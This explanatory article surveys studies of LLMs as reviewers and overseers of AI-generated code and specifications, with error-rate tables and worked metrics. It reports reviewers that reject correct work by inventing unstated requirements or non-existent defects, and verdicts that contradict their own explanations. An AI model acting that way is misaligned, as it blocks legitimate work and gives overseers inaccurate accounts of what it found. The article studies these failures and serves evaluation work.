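# How reliable are language models as reviewers of AI-generated code and specifications?

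## What does it mean for a language model to audit AI-generated work?

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a piece of software before it goes into use. It predates today's artificial intelligence by decades. Fagan published a formal procedure for inspecting code in an IBM journal in 1976, and for most of the time since then, people did both the writing and the reviewing. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of both. They write code, and they write specifications, the documents that set out what a program or another model must do. Teams then ask a language model to check the result, because a model reads quickly and cheaply. An LLM reviewer is a language model asked to find faults in a piece of work, or to pass or fail it. The work under review, which may be a function, a code change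 or a specification, is called the artefact.

Here is a very small artefact that specifies a pipeline of two agents (models that carry out a task with tools). One agent ranks incoming bug reports and the other repairs the bugs.

```
triage.md
  For each new ticket, write one record to queue.json:
    ticket_id       text
    priority_score  whole number from 1 to 5; 1 is the most urgent

repair.md
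  Read queue.json. Each record has:
    ticket_id       text
    fix_priority    whole number from 1 to 5
  Work on the record with the highest fix_priority first.
  Skip any record that has no fix_priority.
```

Each file makes sense by itself, but they fail together because the first agent writes `priority_score` and the second looks for `fix_priority`. The second agent is instructed to skip any record without that field, so it skips all of them. No error message appears, and the queue never gets shorter.

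A script of a few lines can detect the mismatch. It collects the field names that the first file writes and those that the second file reads, then prints any name that is read but never written, in this case `fix_priority`. Its output is the same on every run. However, the script can't determine which of the two names was intended, and someone had to anticipate this kind of fault to write it.

An LLM reviewer with both files in its prompt will probably also report the mismatch, explain its consequence and suggest a fix. It may add that the files seem to disagree about which end of the scale is urgent, which the script never checked. It may also flag one or two things that are fine. If the prompt contains only one file, the reviewer can't find the mismatch. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) planted a mismatch of this kind in a four-file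 specification of about 114 lines and gave all four files to models from four vendors, three times each. The models caught it in 11 of the 12 runs. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for longer documents, and the production audit that the two field names come from exposed the mismatch only in its eighth round.

A person, by contrast, can find out whether any other program already reads `queue.json`, choose which name to keep, and ask whether skipping unranked records was ever a good idea, which can't be determined from either file.

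### A verdict and a search

People use "review" to mean either giving a verdict or searching for faults. To give a verdict, the reviewer passes or fails a single artefact. To search, the reviewer lists the faults in an artefact that has an unknown number of them, possibly none. Most headlines about how good AI is at code review don't distinguish the two tasks, but *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) does, calling the first "defective change prediction" and the second "review comment generation".

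The same model can look excellent at giving verdicts and poor at searching for problems. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested verdicts on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In each pair, one module meets the specification and the other doesn't, and the model sees only one module at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved three of the 114 faulty modules, or 2.6%. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested searches on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and counted how many of the problems raised by human reviewers the model also raised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.7% of them.

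Part of that gap comes from the material. Mahmud's modules run from 6 to 134 lines, while the pull requests in Kumar's collection add 218 lines on average and touch about nine files. But the scores would differ even on identical material. If an artefact has five faults and the reviewer notices one, its verdict of "fail" is correct even though it has found only a fifth of the faults.

A verdict can also be right by accident. In one of Mahmud's cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset logic was wrong, but the defect they cited was a legal language construct, and neither mentioned the reset. Both verdicts count as successes, although scoring the same reviews as searches for defects would give each model a false alarm and a miss. This happens often among the weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and gave the real reason for only 41%.

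A high score for finding problems does not guarantee good verdicts on whether work should pass. A reviewer that always reports a problem will never pass a clean artefact, and a benchmark without clean artefacts will not reveal this. Every pull request in Kumar's set had received at least two substantive human comments, so the results do not show how the models would handle a change that needed none.

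### What a program can decide and what a reader must judge

Some faults are mechanically checkable, meaning that a fixed procedure can decide whether they are present. A deterministic check is a program that runs such a procedure and always gives the same answer for the same input. Examples include tests, linters (programs that scan code for known bad patterns) and schema validators (programs that compare data with a declared format). The result of a judgement-based check is a reader's opinion, whether the reader is a model or a person.

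| | A fixed procedure can decide | A reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A call passes two arguments to a function that takes three | A function's name will mislead the next programmer |
| Code | An import names a package that the project does not list | A comment explains the code badly |
| Code | A function returns 11 where a test expects 10 | The change solves a problem that nobody had |
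| Specification | One file writes a field under a name that no other file reads | A requirement is too vague to build from |
| Specification | A link points to a section that no longer exists | A rule misses what the customer wanted |
| Specification | Two files state different version numbers | A gap is serious enough to delay the release |

The urgency scale in the small specification is a borderline case. `triage.md` makes 1 the most urgent, and `repair.md` tells the agent to start with the "highest" `fix_priority`. If "highest" means the largest number, the agent will repair the least urgent bug first. If it means the most urgent, the files agree. Once someone corrects the field name, a script that compares names will pass both files in either case. But if each file stated the direction of the scale in its own field, the same kind of script could compare the two entries. Whether a script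 can catch this kind of fault therefore depends quite a lot on how people write the specification.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, built this division into a system called CrossAudit. Deterministic checks run first, and the system labels their findings "verified" because code can reproduce them. A model from a different vendor than the author model then reads the work, and the system labels its findings "raised", meaning that nobody has reproduced the problem yet. Dong tested the system on small scientific reports with planted faults. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the run log did not all agree, and a check that traced each number to its source flagged all 49. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in every file. The check flagged none of these because the files agreed, while the model flagged 23, usually by working out the right value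 from the program by hand.

Those 25 still count as mechanically checkable rather than as matters of judgement, because rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report is also a fixed procedure. In Dong's study, this procedure missed only four faults, all of them changes to numbers so close to zero that the changes fell within the comparison's tolerance. A fault can be mechanically checkable even if nobody has written the check, and whether someone has written it is often the more pressing question.

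### The measures, computed from one table

Suppose a reviewer gives verdicts on 100 artefacts, of which 20 are faulty. The counts below are invented.

| | Reviewer fails it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty artefacts that the reviewer passes: 2/20, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct artefacts that it fails: 24/80, or 30%. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches, 18/20 or 90%, and for verdicts it is simply the false acceptance rate subtracted from 100%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are justified, here 18/42 or 43%; it would be lower still, with the same two error rates, if faults were rarer. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays nearer to the smaller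 of the two than an ordinary average does:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 0.90}{0.43 + 0.90} \approx 0.58$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Take the true labels as the second rater. The two agree on 18 + 56 = 74 artefacts out of 100. The reviewer fails 42% of artefacts and the labels fail 20%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other they would still both fail 0.42 × 0.20 of the pile and both pass 0.58 × 0.80 of it, which makes 0.548 altogether. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

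$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.548}{1 - 0.548} \approx 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because a reviewer can reach high raw agreement by always giving the majority verdict. A reviewer that passed all 100 artefacts unread would agree with the labels 80% of the time, more often than the reviewer in the table, but its kappa would be exactly 0. Chance agreement had a milder effect when Mahmud had two models judge whether the reviewers' explanations were sound. The models agreed on 93% of explanations, but kappa was 0.54 because nearly all the explanations were sound, so chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement.

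For a search, the bottom right cell of the table can't be filled, because nobody can count the absent faults that the reviewer rightly did not report. That rules out kappa and a false rejection rate for individual findings, but leaves precision, recall and F1. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, compute these by matching a reviewer's findings to a list of known problems. A known problem is a hit if at least one finding matches it and a miss if none does, and a finding that matches nothing is a false alarm. A reviewer can therefore report the same fault five times without lowering its score. Kumar matches findings to problems one to one, so duplicates earn no extra credit, and sets aside accurate remarks that no human made instead of treating them as inventions. As a result, the same list of findings can get noticeably different scores under the two schemes.

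Papers on code review disagree about which class to call "positive", so the same term can refer to opposite errors. Mahmud makes "buggy" the positive class, while *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses "correct". The latter paper's false positive rate of 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of Python tasks is therefore the share of faulty programs that the model passed, and its false negative rate of 26.2% is the share of correct programs that the model rejected. In Dong's study, a "false positive" is an objection to correct code. Kumar uses the abbreviation FPR for the share of a model's comments that are fabricated. To avoid this ambiguity, from here on "false acceptance" means passing faulty code and "false rejection" means rejecting correct code, whatever terms the original paper used.

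The two rates should also be read together, because a reviewer can lower one and raise the other by becoming stricter or more lenient, without getting better at telling good work from bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating strictness from skill, to study five LLM overseers. When the overseers were given more elaborate accounts of the steps the audited model claimed to have taken, they still detected errors at a rate near the ceiling, but some of them began to raise more false alarms. Recall alone would have shown almost no change. The wording of the task can also affect both rates. Dong had a model review scientific programs, each written as one step of a larger problem, and then rewrote the task description to ask for that step instead of the whole problem. Over eight readings of the same programs, false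 rejections fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of faulty programs caught fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures need an answer key, and every way of making one leaves something out. The key often comes from tests. Dong counts a program as faulty if it passes the tests that the model that wrote it could see but fails a hidden set. A hidden test can be wrong, though, or can require a value that the specification never settled. Two model raters later thought this was the case for 44 of 57 faulty programs that three families of reviewer had all missed. For circuits, simulation serves the same purpose and can also mislabel correct work. In a first set of 120 pairs, Mahmud's simulator failed six modules whose logic was equivalent to the reference, and those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Faults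 planted by an experimenter have a known location but tend to be too easy to find. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Expert labels cover matters that no test reaches, but they record only what the experts mentioned, and experts disagree. The annotators who checked pull requests for Zeng and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.66 before they discussed their differences. Later fixes reveal faults that everyone overlooked at the time. Zeng and colleagues looked for these with SZZ, an algorithm that traces a repair back to the change that made it necessary, but it cannot find faults that nobody has repaired yet, and it sometimes picks the wrong change.

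The answer key can also be wrong about work it marks as clean. Dong prepared 74 sets of scientific results that were meant to contain no faults, and the model objected to 12 of them. Dong read each objection and found that eight pointed to real defects introduced by accident when the sets were built, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. Automatic scoring would have counted all 12 as false rejections.

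## Which way do LLM reviewers err when they must pass or fail a piece of work?

When the work is short and a test suite can expose its faults, LLM reviewers mostly err by rejecting correct work. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmud's 114 pairs of hardware modules. One module in each pair passes a testbench, a program that simulates the circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones, and the other fails it. In 97 pairs the fault is a mistake made by a code-writing model, and engineers wrote the other 17 faults by hand.

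The reviewer can't run anything. It must answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain, with a confidence score and a short reason. Because both modules in a pair share a specification, the two error rates are measured on the same set of designs.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules passed | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% |
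| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Eleven of the twelve reviewers passed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so almost all of the difference between them is in how often they rejected correct ones (right-hand column). Together, the twelve rejected correct modules 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times, or 5.5 false rejections for each missed fault. Llama accounts for 30 of the 59 missed faults, and without it the ratio rises to nearly 10. A bigger, more expensive model does not reliably reduce false rejections. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, rejected far fewer correct modules than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Turning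 on Haiku's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, left its accuracy unchanged at 97.4%.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, some invented requirements about timing or reset style that were not in the specification, and some objected to legal constructs from a newer dialect. In an example of the first, a correct module shifts a 4-bit value left and stores it in an 8-bit wire. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote, with a stated confidence of 0.98, that the shift would cut the result to 4 bits, but Verilog performs the shift at the width of the wider destination, so no bits are lost.

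At least one "false" rejection looks justified. All twelve reviewers rejected a module that contradicts one cell of a table of values in its specification, a discrepancy that its testbench doesn't catch. This was one of only two false rejections by Claude Haiku 5.5.

Reviewers missed planted faults only about a third as often as real ones on the same designs, so the low miss rates would have been even lower had the test used planted faults. The planted faults were mutants, correct modules with a single operator or value changed automatically. Mahmud suggests that a flipped comparison stands out, while a model-written fault sits in code that the model generated to look right. Difficulty also varied among mutants. Across the full set, reviewers missed 6 of 120 in which the two branches of a conditional had been swapped, and none of 132 with a changed logical operator. Reviewers wrongly rejected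 correct modules at nearly the same rate in both tests (22% and 21%), so a benchmark built from mutants understates how often reviewers miss faults but barely changes the measured rate of false alarms.

### What reviewers claim to see in correct code

Jin and Chen had reported the same lean in March 2026, on Python and on mostly older models. They took more than 700 tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct function with a faulty one for each. Their first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second asked for the verdict and then an explanation, and the third also asked the model to fix any code it had rejected. On MBPP, the largest of the collections, the five models rejected these shares of the correct functions:

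| Reviewer | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o shows the effect people cite the paper for, which is that richer prompts make reviewers harsher. With the fullest prompt it rejected 451 correct functions instead of 184, while the number of faulty functions it passed fell from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 extra false rejections for every faulty function it stopped passing. On HumanEval its false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. The other models in the table don't consistently show this effect. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash moved by five points or less, and Mistral became more lenient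 when asked for an explanation, then harsher when asked for a fix as well.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by main complaint. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A reviewer that rejects the function because it crashes on an empty list, which the task never mentions, has added a requirement. One that rejects it for stopping the loop an item early, when it doesn't, has reported a boundary error that doesn't exist.

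| Main complaint about correct code | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14.1% |
| A boundary is off by one | 13.2% |
| The code violates the specification, which the model misread | 11.7% |
| Everything else, including style, speed and rounding | 12.8% |

The largest and vaguest category contains broad claims that the algorithm is wrong, often without an input that would prove it, so it describes the complaints without explaining what caused them. Telling the reviewer to ignore style and performance would remove few false rejections, because most of the complaints concern what the code does. Asking for a concrete input and the wrong output it produces addresses the problem more directly, since someone can run the code on that input to check the claim. Jin and Chen recommend this, and they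 also tested a filter that runs the model's proposed fix against the original code.

Some of these rejections may also be fair. Jin and Chen count the published solution as correct but concede that a model may reject it under another plausible reading of the task. MBPP is especially prone to this problem. Dong cites an outside paper that lists twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the plainest prompt, rejected 58.5% of correct functions on MBPP but 26.2% on HumanEval.

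### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Reasoning step by step usually improves a model's answers, but asking a reviewer to explain itself fails to help, largely because of the order of the output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, a model with no hidden reasoning has chosen it before writing the explanation. Jin and Chen's prompts all ask for the verdict first, and so does Mahmud's standard prompt.

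Mahmud then tested separately two changes that people usually make together: placing the reason before the verdict, and telling the model to trace the signals and timing step by step. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Reviewer | Verdict first | Verdict first, told to trace | Reason first | Reason first, told to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% / 58.8% | 3.5% / 61.4% | 10.5% / 33.3% | 8.8% / 19.3% |
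| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% / 53.5% | 3.5% / 58.8% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 14.0% / 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% / 38.6% | 1.8% / 34.2% | 2.6% / 27.2% | 3.5% / 15.8% |

Tracing after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered average accuracy by about a point. Putting the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and both changes together raised it by 13. Under the standard prompt, Mahmud also found 15 answers in which a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. In one, Gemma's explanation found that a module meant to compute the XNOR function computed XOR instead and concluded that the code was buggy, but the recorded verdict was the "correct" it had given at the start. When the reason came first, the verdicts in all 15 cases were right.

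Part of the gain comes from leniency, though. GPT-4.1 mini made 40 fewer false rejections on the 114 correct modules, but passed 13 more of the 114 faulty ones. If one module in ten were faulty, that would mean about 316 fewer false rejections and about 11 more missed faults per 1,000 modules. Most teams would still find that worthwhile, but a team whose missed faults end up in manufactured chips might not. Gemma's false rejections fell by more than half with no rise in missed faults, which looks like an improvement in telling good modules from bad.

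Reviewers that already reasoned at length improved little. Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97.4% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 96.9% to 98.2%. GPT-5.4, which answers briefly, still rejected 19.3% of correct modules, down from 28.9%. Taking the majority of five answers from one model made almost no difference, but a vote among models from different vendors helped a little.

The order of the output explains why explanations didn't improve GPT-4o's verdicts in Jin and Chen's study, but not why explanations made the verdicts so much harsher. The wording of the fullest prompt may be one reason. Its second and third steps apply only if the answer was no, which a model may take as a hint that the work has a fault. Jin and Chen didn't test this, but they accept that a prompt can change the standard a model applies as well as the care it takes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a more extreme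 case. Its prompt told six models to act as statistical reviewers and review a colleague's claim "for any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim. Raising a concern is milder than failing the work, but a pipeline that treats any concern as a failure would have rejected all of those valid claims.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

To find out how often reviewers were right by accident, Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation against the specification, both modules and the simulator's output, without knowing which reviewer had written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. A person checked the 50 explanations that the judges had marked as citing a non-existent defect, and agreed with them on 48.

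Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real fault. The judges accepted every explanation from the best reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro (113) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (110). GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which rejected more than half of the correct modules, supported nine and eight of their correct rejections, respectively, with false claims. A strict reviewer's low miss rate is therefore partly due to luck, though only slightly for most of these models.

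Jin and Chen got worse results with a harder test, which checked whether an explanation described the symptom of a fault and whether it identified the type of cause, such as a wrong operator or a wrong value. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations correctly described the symptom for 97.5% of the faulty functions it had rejected, but identified the type of cause for only 65.0%. A developer who acts on an explanation that gets only the symptom right knows that the output is wrong but might look for the reason in the wrong place. GPT-4o graded all the explanations, including its own, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

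Models also differ in how their verdicts contradict their explanations. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it passed the code while describing a fault. A pipeline that keeps only the verdict can't detect these contradictions.

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for reading its explanation. In Mahmud's study, Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules but got 48 wrong overall, so no confidence threshold could have removed its false rejections. Models that reasoned at length gave much better calibrated confidence scores.

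### What a rejection is worth when faults are rare

Half of the modules in these benchmarks are faulty. The share is lower in most real work, so at the same error rates, a rejected module is less likely to be faulty. For example, a team might have 1,000 modules, of which 100 are faulty. At Mahmud's error rates, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (without thinking) would miss the same share of those faults, so any difference in how many modules they reject would come from sound modules rejected by mistake.

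| Step | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules rejected | 100 × (1 − 0.035) = 96.5 | 100 × (1 − 0.035) = 96.5 |
| Correct modules rejected | 900 × 0.289 = 260.1 | 900 × 0.018 = 16.2 |
| All rejections | 356.6 | 112.7 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 96.5 / 356.6 ≈ 27% | 96.5 / 112.7 ≈ 86% |

With GPT-5.4, nearly three rejections in four send an engineer after a fault that doesn't exist. With Claude Haiku 5.5 it's about one in seven. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the work is faulty,

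$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FA})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FA}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FR}}$$

where FA is the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate. When $\pi$ is small, the second term of the denominator takes over, and the false rejection rate decides nearly everything. If only 2% of the modules were faulty, GPT-5.4's rejections would be right about 6% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5's about 52%. On a half-faulty benchmark the same reviewers would reach 77% and 98%, which is why a benchmark score can make both look usable.

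A pass from either reviewer lowers the chance that a module is faulty from 10% to about half a percent. GPT-5.4 passes about 643 modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 887, and in each case between three and four of them are faulty. GPT-5.4 is harsher but lets through no fewer faults, and it creates 244 more needless investigations. If engineers respond by ignoring its rejections, as people tend to do with an alarm that's usually wrong, they will also miss the real faults it catches.

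The 86% figure is uncertain because it is based on two false rejections among 114 correct modules. The 95% confidence interval for the false rejection rate runs from about 0.2% to 6.2%. At the upper end, only 63% of the rejections would be right.

### Faults that tests miss

Mahmud's faulty modules all fail a testbench, so their labels are trustworthy, but a team with the testbench wouldn't need the reviewer to find them. A reviewer is most useful for faults that the tests miss, and on those it can err in the opposite direction.

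Dong's 110 faulty Python functions had all passed the visible tests. The tasks were no longer than Jin and Chen's, and half of the reference solutions had six lines or fewer. In a single reading, GPT-5.6 Terra, CrossAudit's default reviewer, caught 10.7% of the faulty functions and passed the rest. Even over eight readings combined, it rejected only 16.0% of the correct functions. GPT-6 Astra, reasoning at high effort, caught 32.7% of the faulty functions over four readings and rejected 10.7% of the correct ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, since many of these faults depend on behaviour that the specification never settled. Still, the claim that LLM reviewers rarely pass faulty code should be limited to faults that ordinary tests would expose.

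The direction of error also depends on what counts as a rejection and on the material under review. Dong's system fails a function only if the reviewer grades a finding as a "blocker". Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected about 3.6% of the faulty functions and 3.3% of the correct ones over eight readings, so it came close to not distinguishing them at all. When Dong counted any finding as a rejection, the same readings rejected 59.1% of the faulty functions and 34.0% of the correct ones. On Mahmud's modules, where the same model had to choose between "correct" and "buggy", it missed 2.6% of the faults.

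Outside code review, some model judges also lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on systems that grade answers during training, cites an LLM that judged solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The LLM accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The synthesis also describes a specialised grader that leaned towards rejection, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong answers in that case were artificially corrupted. So although over-rejection is common among LLM code reviewers, it is not a fixed property of language models.

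Results on scientific and statistical code give more support to the original pattern. After Dong reworded the scientific tasks so that each asked for a single step, GPT-5.6 Terra, reading each program once, rejected 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Dong also cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which LLM reviewers nearly always detected flaws planted in statistical workflows, but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. The planted flaws may have made detection look easier than it is, as Mahmud's mutants did.

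Newer models also reject correct work when they write a checking program instead of giving an opinion. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to judge records of work done by AI agents. The programs by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 correct records (35%), and those by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 480 (31%). Some of these rejections happened because the programs mishandled their input, and others because their rules were wrong.

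### Large changes and specifications

Neither paired study tells us much about the average pull request in Kumar's collection, which adds about ten times as many lines as Mahmud's median module contains. If a reviewer judged ten modules independently and failed the whole change after objecting to any of them, a false rejection rate of 1.8% per module would become

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{10} \approx 17\%$$

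for a change with no faults. At GPT-5.4's 28.9% it would be 97%. Real reviewers don't work this way, and their errors aren't independent, so this is a rough guide to the direction rather than a forecast. A large change also gives a reviewer more chances to be right by accident, by overlooking the real fault and objecting to something harmless elsewhere.

Size and complexity may increase false rejections. Mahmud's longer designs, which had several interacting blocks, drew the most false rejections. Dong gave reviewers data tables of 120 rows, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 67 of the 140 clean ones. In at least 48 cases, it made a false claim about the file, such as giving the wrong number of rows. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected only four of the same clean tables, so the failure isn't inevitable at that size.

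Direct measurements on realistic changes are scarce because few such changes have been verified as clean. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong, with only 35 correct patches for comparison. A reviewer that rejected none of the 35 could still falsely reject up to 10% of correct patches, at 95% confidence. By the arithmetic above, that range is wide enough to include both useful and annoying reviewers.

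There is even less evidence on how models review specifications. Both paired studies use the specification as the standard for judging code and don't test whether the specification itself is sound. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) comes closer. It had models compare written task instructions with the programs meant to carry them out. In one case, the instruction called for a correlation across protein-coding genes, but the program first filtered the data by expression level, a step missing from the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, pinpointed 13 of 24 issues that experts had corrected. This suggests a much higher miss rate than Mahmud's, but the models were searching for issues, not passing or failing the work. All 17 tasks in the comparison had also needed correction, so it can't measure how often models wrongly reject a sound instruction.

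A clean specification is also harder to define than a clean module. A simulator can confirm that a circuit gives the right outputs, but almost any document could be more explicit. In Dong's study, GPT-5.6 Terra rejected four clean tables, each time on the grounds that the columns needed fuller descriptions. Whether these were false rejections depends on how much detail the next reader needs.

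## How many real faults does an open-ended AI review find?

A reviewer that only has to pass or fail a piece of work can stop at the first fault it finds. An open-ended review has no such stopping point, because nobody knows in advance how many faults there are. If the reviewer stops early, it misses faults, and if it keeps going, it starts to report things that are fine. Long material makes the search harder, since the line that proves a fault may be several files away from it. Engineers also have to spend time checking each finding, and a single search can return ten imaginary faults, whereas a wrong verdict gives them only one to chase.

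Published recall figures for recent models range from about 11% to about 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the models read, what instructions they had and how strictly the researchers scored them, so a recall figure means little without those details.

### Short functions that pass their tests

Dong studied what limits an AI reviewer's recall, using artefacts too short for length to be the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 Python problems, whose descriptions have a median length of 41 words. These solutions include the 110 faulty functions described earlier, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

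The reviewer received the description, the visible tests and the function, and could return any number of findings. As before, a function counted as caught if the reviewer reported at least one "blocker". The blocker didn't have to describe the fault that the hidden tests exposed, so the recall figures may overstate how often the reviewers found the real fault.

Eight readings combined raised GPT-5.6 Terra's catch rate from 10.7% to 30.0%. The eighth reading still added about two points, so Dong doesn't claim to have reached a ceiling. Changing the instructions or the model also moved the result:

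| Reviewer | Faulty functions caught | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings, told to find what the visible tests do not cover | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra pooled, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra at high effort, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions doubled Terra's recall but more than doubled its false rejections. If one function in ten were faulty, Terra would catch 31 more faulty functions per 1,000 reviewed and reject 186 more correct ones, or six false alarms for each extra fault caught. The added sentence had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rule about how to grade findings made no measurable difference.

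It's also unclear whether the extra findings lead to better code. In a smaller test with 56 faulty and 56 correct functions, the added sentence raised the number of faulty functions flagged in one reading from 10 to 25. After the model that wrote the code revised it once, the share of functions passing the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the sentence than without it. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1 points, so there may have been no improvement.

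Switching to a stronger model looks more like a real gain. With four readings by each model, Dong found that GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than Terra and rejected about the same share of correct ones. Dong labels this comparison exploratory, and the interval for the difference is wide (2.9 to 21.3 points).

A better specification may also help. Dong took 32 of the never-caught functions whose problem descriptions didn't specify the behaviour being tested, and had a model add one rule to each description. The reviewer then correctly diagnosed nine of the faults, up from none, while adding filler text of the same length led to no correct diagnoses. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

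Terra caught a much larger share of planted faults than natural ones. Over eight readings, it caught 90 of 92 functions with planted faults, compared with 33 of the 110 with natural faults. The two sets came from different problems, which could explain part of the gap. Planted faults aren't always easy to find, though. Over four readings of Dong's 120-row data tables, Terra flagged 65 of 140 tables with a planted fault, and 61 of those flags concerned the actual fault. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows.

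An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and wrote up these studies under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra, one of the reviewers under test, checked the reports. This reliance on AI probably has little effect on the catch rates for the Python functions, because running the hidden tests decided which functions were faulty. It could affect the judgements about unclear specifications more, since no person rated anything.

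### Pull requests with several problems

Dong's functions effectively have one fault each. Zeng and colleagues ran a test closer to everyday review, using 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half contain at least one problem that the original reviewers raised, about 950 in total, and the other half have no known problems. The average pull request adds 118 lines and changes between six and seven files.

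The newest model in the study, GPT-5, found 35.9% of the problems, and its precision, the share of its findings that matched a problem, was 14.7%. It found 65.0% of the problems that affect what the code does, but its precision on those was still only 14.9%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the other problems, such as poorly organised code, are partly a matter of taste, so one reviewer may raise what another would accept.

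Recall fell steeply as the number of problems in a pull request rose, as the table shows for Gemini 2.5 Pro using the review tool PR-Review. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Known problems in the pull request | Share of problems found | Findings per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.3 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 24.5% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 16.1% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 11.8% | 1.6 |
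| 5 or more | 8.9% | 1.5 |

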